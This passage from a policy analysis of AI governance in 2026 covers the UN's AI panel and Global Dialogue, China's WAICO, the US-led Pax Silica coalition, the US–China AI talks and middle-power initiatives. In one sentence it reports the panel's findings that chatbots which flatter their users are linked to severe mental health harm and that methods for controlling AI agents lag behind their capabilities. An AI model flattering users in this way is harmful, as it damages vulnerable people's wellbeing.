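- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could agree with all four without changing anything. The summits are not to blame for this, because Guterres's 2023 plan for an annual forum had already ruled out negotiated outcomes. The format would have made negotiation difficult anyway. If each of 163 delegations spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take up more than eight of the twelve hours in two six-hour days.

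The delegations also disagreed about priorities. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them, nor did Türkiye or Japan. This split doesn't follow membership in small groups, since Japan is in the G7 and Uruguay isn't.

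Funding is another weakness of the panel and the Dialogue. Under resolution 79/325, the UN secretariat has to support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions that donors must disclose. The United States owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget, and its president has told officials to cut funding for international bodies. Both bodies therefore depend partly on a budget that the United States, their main opponent, can strain by withholding money.

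Guterres also plans a global fund to help countries use AI. Baerbock said in Geneva that it would be ready by the next Dialogue, but could not give an amount. She thought that money was "hardly the challenge" in a world with trillions of dollars. That is optimistic, because the UN had just created two bodies without a new budget.

The resolution calls for the Dialogue to meet every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, but schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. Participants at the Brookings meeting understood this as a mandate for only one more session. The panel's members serve for three years. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Compact.

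Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and this limit became stricter during the negotiations. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" described only the Compact. By 17 July, the text applied it to the resolution and to everything both bodies would do.

### Capacity first, safety second

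Only governments ranked capacity-building first in their written submissions. Capacity-building means providing the training, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first.

The makeup of the General Assembly supports the claim that wide membership dilutes safety work. Only governments vote there, and most of them have no frontier developers to regulate. If they set the agenda, safety has to compete with subjects they care about more. In Geneva, safety was the subject of one of the four thematic sessions.

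The ranking doesn't show how much less governments cared about safety, or whether they put it second or sixth. It combines all governments, so it can't show whether G7 members answered differently from the rest. It also doesn't show what governments would accept. A government that most wants training for its officials may be quite willing to support a rule on testing.

Some capacity-building is also safety work, because most countries can't yet assess the most capable models themselves. Teaching Ghanaian or Peruvian officials to test models, for example, would reduce the risk that those countries pose to others, though a programme that only bought more chips might increase that risk.

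Including more kinds of participants seems to have moved the consultation towards safety, since the companies, researchers and campaigners gave it top priority. So the fact that governments make the decisions is a bigger problem for safety than the number of participants. Having fewer governments decide doesn't solve that, since the seven at Évian did not take up severe-risk thresholds.

A universal body could also trade one priority for the other, with rich countries offering training and computing power in return for promises to test models and report incidents. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to technology as the one theme in Geneva that could deliver real commitments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. Nobody has yet made such an offer at the Dialogue,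 and the countries with the most to offer include the United States.

### A panel that makes no recommendations

The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the members.

The report also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harm. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

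A week later Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel's rules give some protection. Members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their terms, and cannot be UN employees. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and the rules don't limit how many members have ties to AI companies. Companies may also donate to the panel's work.

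Governments can nominate candidates for the AI panel, and the General Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. After that, governments have less control over the panel than they do over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries for policymakers they must approve line by line. Resolution 79/325 requires no such approval, so the AI panel can more easily publish findings that governments don't welcome, though governments can also disown them more easily.

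The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Both reports cover biological risks, cyberattacks, jobs and deepfakes, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The UN report also covers subjects such as human rights, the environment and children's safety.

Producing two reports on similar evidence takes time that a small pool of experts could spend on other work. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law, a sign of influence that the newer UN report hasn't had time to match. But the UN report reaches governments that had no part in the summits. The United States supported neither the latest safety report nor the appointment of the UN panel, so it isn't choosing between them based on who took part.

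### A "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The UN expects the G7, the OECD and the summits to keep working on AI. Participants at one session in Geneva discussed connecting them through a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as a way to link existing initiatives and make national rules compatible without creating a global regulator. Smaller coalitions could go ahead on particular subjects, such as pooling computing power or detecting deepfakes, and others could adopt the results.

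Costa Rica proposed that countries agree by 2027 on a first version of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A regulator in Nairobi could then understand a report written for one in Brussels, but might not receive it, because a common format wouldn't oblige anyone to share reports.

The G7 and G20 steer organisations such as the IMF through money and votes. On AI, the UN would be trying to steer the small groups without either. Its main tool so far is a voluntary online hub where governments and others list their projects. Chatham House accepts that the approach can't constrain the United States or China, and expects it to work best among other countries. It also warns that the successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, could give the approach a low priority, although only the General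 Assembly can abolish the Dialogue.

UN agencies also create small groups. On 2 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. It has about 44 members, including the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it doesn't compete directly with the Dialogue, but most governments have no seat on it. If executives find the Commission a more convenient way to meet heads of state, they could give less attention to the Dialogue, which is open to all governments.

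### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the Dialogue's co-chairs, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, and South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit.

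Their task is harder than the first pair's. Under Resolution 79/325, they must hold talks among governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the review of the Compact, which the NYU centre dates to September 2027, a month before the earliest date Oweke gave. The panel's next annual report is also due at the Dialogue, and the panel has begun publishing shorter briefs in the meantime.

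The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the openness that makes the forum legitimate also makes agreement harder. The resolution doesn't specify what happens if a few governments refuse to agree. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States could keep the text as vague as the Geneva summary. If the Assembly votes, it could do what it may do on tax and adopt a stronger text without the United States, which has most of the computing power.

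Renewing the two bodies should be easier. The 117 countries that voted for the panel's members would form a majority even if every other country voted against renewal. But participants at the Brookings meeting doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

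## Rival groups and great-power talks on AI in 2026

The UN's AI bodies can do little about frontier models without the United States and China, and in 2026 both countries were recruiting others into their own groups. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July, nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue closed in Geneva. The United States enlarged Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the chips, minerals and energy AI needs. In September the two governments agreed to talk to each other about AI. That month, leaders of middle powers (countries with considerable influence, but less than those two) issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN.

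| Grouping | Members | Form and admission | What it can do | Relation to the UN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO | 38 founding states, by China's count | Treaty open to all states; its Council approves applicants | Adopt decisions, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Promises to support the UN's work on AI |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Non-binding declaration; no state has a right to join | Coordinate investment and export controls | Works outside the UN |
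| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Bilateral talks | Whatever both accept | Works outside the UN |
| Call for Control | Leaders of middle powers | Political statement | Put pressure on other governments and on companies | Issued at the UN |

### An open treaty with its headquarters in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. A year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement, and by 12 August China's foreign minister had put the number of founders at 38. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 of them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The 37 are mostly in Asia and Africa and include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil, but no member of the G7 or the EU. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's land and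 population. Both shares are closer to two-fifths, and more than two-fifths of the group's population lives in China.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Any state can apply to join, and WAICO's Council decides on applications. The Council can act only if two-thirds of the members are present. It aims for consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

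With 38 members, WAICO's quorum would be 26. Adopting a decision would take 18 votes if only 26 members voted, and 26 if all 38 did. Each member has one vote, so China can't veto a decision alone the way the United States can at the IMF. WAICO's rules therefore make it a universal body rather than a small-group forum, though only about a fifth of the UN's members have signed up.

China has other sources of influence. It hosts WAICO's headquarters and keeps the official record of who has joined. Sytnik notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that the WAICO agreement asks the Council to consider geographical balance when it picks a chair and staff, but doesn't require regions to take turns. The agreement also provides for no permanent, independent scientific advice, although WAICO intends to align its members' technical standards. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of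 large emerging economies, and is broadly sympathetic to the project.

Funding could matter more than either of these. The Council will base annual dues on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, including its special class for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. But Sytnik finds no limit on one donor's share of the budget and no requirement to publish a list of donations. If China paid for most of WAICO's work, the other members could still outvote it but might hesitate to.

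The agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature decided to ratify it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. China and Russia together provide only two of the three ratifications required.

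The threshold is low enough that WAICO could begin with three members, two of which would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that its future would be in doubt if few others followed. On 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Most of the 38 founders have therefore only said they want to belong, and many of their legislatures have yet to act.

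WAICO's main attraction is practical help. Its first priority is capacity-building, and its second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. Sytnik argues that the UN can offer 193 states a place to agree on principles but doesn't hand out chips, cloud computing or rights to use models.

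WAICO's treaty doesn't oblige China to share its AI models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. WAICO's members could keep using Chinese models whose weights are already public, but would have no claim to future models.

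### Pax Silica and Kazakhstan

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration when the United States launched the coalition in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to the American technology think tank ITIF (2026). The EU joined on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a way to strengthen supply chains and create business for European firms. The AI Opportunity Statement, also from 2026, has 35 signatories, who endorse a "shared vision" with the United States but commit to little else.

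Pax Silica chooses its members for what they contribute to a supply chain, which resembles Victor's rule of inviting the most important countries. Kazakhstan qualified because it has critical minerals. Three weeks after signing the declaration in Washington, it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. It is the only country known to have joined both.

The US State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Under the draft, countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters the point was that "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters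 could not establish when the United States would send it or whether the wording would change.

RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* shows how much Kazakhstan would risk by defying such a demand. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips. It plans to work with an American developer on a $10 billion group of data centres with 100,000 more Nvidia chips. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published. The chips matter most to its AI industry, though China supplies other parts of it.

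Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kazakhstan values its ties to Pax Silica, the American group, at 10 and WAICO at 3. It now benefits from both, but if it had to choose, it would leave WAICO. A country with no useful minerals and no prospect of an American data centre might value the two at 1 and 3, and would choose WAICO. A rule against belonging to both would therefore push the countries the United States most wants towards Pax Silica and leave WAICO with a larger share of poor countries.

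The threat could also be weaker than it appears from these numbers. Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence for its first supercomputer in December 2024, a year before Pax Silica existed, so it can buy chips without being a member. Expulsion would hurt much more if the United States also refused licences, but the draft, as Reuters quotes it, threatens only exclusion from the coalition. Expulsion would also hurt the United States, which wants the minerals. In late October, Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups.

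Other countries are keeping their options open more quietly. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, was considering an invitation to WAICO, and Bangladesh chose to be a WAICO observer. If the United States enforces the rule, the main damage to the UN would be indirect. Two blocs with separate suppliers could adopt separate technical standards, which would make it harder for governments at the Dialogue to agree on compatible incident reports or risk categories. But the Dialogue would also become more useful as one of the few places where members of both blocs could meet without having to choose between them.

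### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

A US–China dialogue on AI was announced on 26 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, which interprets it as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails around the two countries' technological rivalry. The agreement that month also provided for a channel between the two governments to deal with AI incidents.

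The two-country talks exclude the other 191 UN members, the most that any talks could leave out. Yet the two participants have most of the world's AI computing power. If a model from one country started attacking the other's networks, a quick explanation could keep the dispute from becoming a military one, and a meeting of 193 delegations couldn't provide that explanation in time. Every other country would benefit from avoiding such a conflict, much as outsiders benefit from the emissions agreements Barrett describes.

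The nuclear precedent is an encouraging example of great-power talks leading to a wider treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave an international disarmament committee identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the article on inspections left blank. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes that strengthened its promises on civilian nuclear technology and disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. This universal body could hardly have produced such a treaty while the two powers disagreed.

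But the two powers had drafted that treaty for everyone to join, and needed other countries to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. An incident channel requires nothing from other countries, so the two governments have no need to bring it to the UN, and other countries have no text to amend. The dialogue would be closer to the nuclear case if it produced a test for dangerous models or a limit on releasing weights, because such a rule would work badly unless other countries adopted it too.

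### The middle powers' call and the Manchester Compact

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models comes from middle powers, a group that by definition excludes the United States and China, where most developers of frontier models are based. Leaders of countries without such developers can ask for strict control without burdening their own companies. Under Underdal's law, leaving out the least willing states makes it easier to agree on an ambitious text, but here those states would have to impose most of the controls.

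Issuing the Call at the UN gave it a large audience and treated the UN as the right place to raise the subject. That somewhat supports the UN's legitimacy, but a statement by leaders there isn't a decision of the General Assembly, and it gives the UN no task or money. The same governments would help the UN more by proposing the Call's demands as part of the common understandings that the Dialogue has to negotiate in New York in May 2027.

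Britain wants to use the G20 instead. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure agreement on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

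The G20 has better membership for this purpose than either bloc because it includes both the United States and China. Five of WAICO's founders (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa) belong to it, assuming Britain invites South Africa back. But its Manchester summit comes six months after the UN's New York meeting. Governments could use the New York meeting to prepare for Manchester, which would make the UN's work more useful, or they could save their concessions for the G20 and leave the Dialogue with another vague text.

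The plan may already be affecting British law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is better evidence than anything from the Seoul summit that small-group promises can delay binding rules. But Britain has only postponed the bill, and a government reluctant to legislate could have found another reason to wait.

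### Rivalry, or an answer to exclusion?

Supporters of WAICO often present it as an answer to exclusive summits. A commentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima process and the UN's advisory body on AI as "partial and often exclusionary". Only the G7 process had excluded China. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Chinese experts sat on the UN body.

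The order of events also suggests that exclusion wasn't China's original motive. President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had invited China. The initiative already contained two of WAICO's main ideas: that each country should decide how to use AI on its territory, and that the UN should help spread the technology's benefits. China's partial exclusion at Bletchley Park and in Seoul came afterwards, so it can't have caused the initiative. It could have helped turn the initiative into an organisation, which China proposed 21 months after the launch.

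China had a stronger grievance about chips than about summits. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times took as a rebuke of American policy. Being cut off from technology is a form of exclusion, but it is part of the rivalry between the two countries, and a seat at every AI summit would not have removed the export controls.

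The other founders had less reason to care about that rivalry, so their motives are a better test. Adan warned in 2023 that countries left out of the early talks might join a coalition led by China. Only four of the 37 founders that SESEC names (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had signed at Bletchley Park, which looks like strong support for Adan's warning.

But most countries in the world had not signed at Bletchley Park, so most members of nearly any new organisation would be outsiders. A fairer comparison leaves out the G7 and EU countries, none of which joined WAICO:

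| Countries outside the G7 and the EU | Number | Named as WAICO founders | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed at Bletchley Park | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Did not sign at Bletchley Park | 144 | 33 | 23% |

Countries that Britain left out of the Bletchley summit were about as likely to join WAICO as countries that attended. The group that attended is so small that one more or one fewer founder would change its share by almost six percentage points. Britain also tended to invite large countries, which China may have tried harder to recruit. Still, if resentment about Bletchley had been the main reason for joining, the gap should be much wider, and more than 33 of the 144 countries left out should have signed by now.

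The founders' own explanations are mostly about technology. Kazakhstan joined WAICO to share good practice, build its abilities and narrow the technology gap, according to a government document reported in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, also expected WAICO to help sell Russian products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Even President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, then talked about infrastructure and institutions rather than seats at summits.

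These statements may understate resentment, because a government that wants help from both sides has reasons not to insult either. Assel Bitabar concludes in RUSI's article that Kazakhstan wanted both technology and a say in the rules. But a country can want a say even if no particular meeting provoked it.

India also shows that a country can sympathise with outsiders without joining WAICO. It often speaks for developing countries but has stayed out, as have Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Only seven of the eleven countries Sytnik counts as BRICS members signed. In their September declaration in Delhi, BRICS leaders welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which was founded the day before the conference opened. India hosted its own AI summit in February and wants to lead developing countries itself, so joining a Chinese organisation has less appeal.

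Exclusion explains the other groupings even less well. The United States had a seat at every important AI meeting, and it founded Pax Silica because it feared depending on China for minerals and wanted an advantage in AI. The dialogue exists because two rivals can harm each other. Exclusion is a more plausible motive for the leaders of middle powers, who have no seat in those talks. But they issued their Call in the same month the dialogue was announced, so they were more likely responding to the models themselves, or to years of watching others make the decisions.

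### Guterres in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also argued for the UN's own Dialogue on the grounds that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

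The Secretary-General's presence gave WAICO some of the UN's legitimacy. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and its third priority is to help the UN play a better role, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. WAICO can also admit other international organisations as observers. By attending, the Secretary-General had a better chance of holding WAICO's founders to their commitments to the UN. But the visit also had a drawback for the UN, because the United States already objected that China could gain influence through international organisations.

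WAICO could compete with the UN most directly for money. China is one of the few countries able to pay for the global AI fund that Guterres wants, and it could have offered every WAICO training place through the UN instead. But if WAICO didn't exist, China might have run the same programmes by itself, as it has done with much of its foreign aid. So far, WAICO has drawn a possible donor's attention away from the UN but hasn't taken any money the UN already had.

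WAICO has not drawn governments away from the UN's meetings either. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended the events in Shanghai, and even more countries had sent delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva earlier that month, so many governments evidently attended both.

The two organisations' work overlaps more clearly in standards and rules. Magliveras thinks that the UN's current AI bodies can't produce binding rules, but that WAICO might. If it does, he expects its work to reach the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel. American ideas reached the General Assembly by much the same route in 2024. WAICO's members would start with up to 38 votes there and need at least 59 more for a majority of all 193.

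A WAICO text would give the UN something concrete to negotiate, which the Geneva meeting lacked. It would also put the UN in a difficult position if the text was widely seen as China's. Sytnik thinks WAICO still has to prove it is truly multilateral, and SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's members will write standards together or adopt Chinese ones. If the members changed a Chinese proposal early on, or outvoted China on how to spend the budget, that would be good evidence that they have real influence.

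Pax Silica takes over little of the UN's work, since the UN has never managed the supply of chips or minerals. But many governments at the Dialogue want computing power most, and the coalition offers shared investment projects only to its members. Each time the United States offers a data centre as a reward for joining, rich countries have one less thing to offer at the UN in exchange for promises about testing and incidents.
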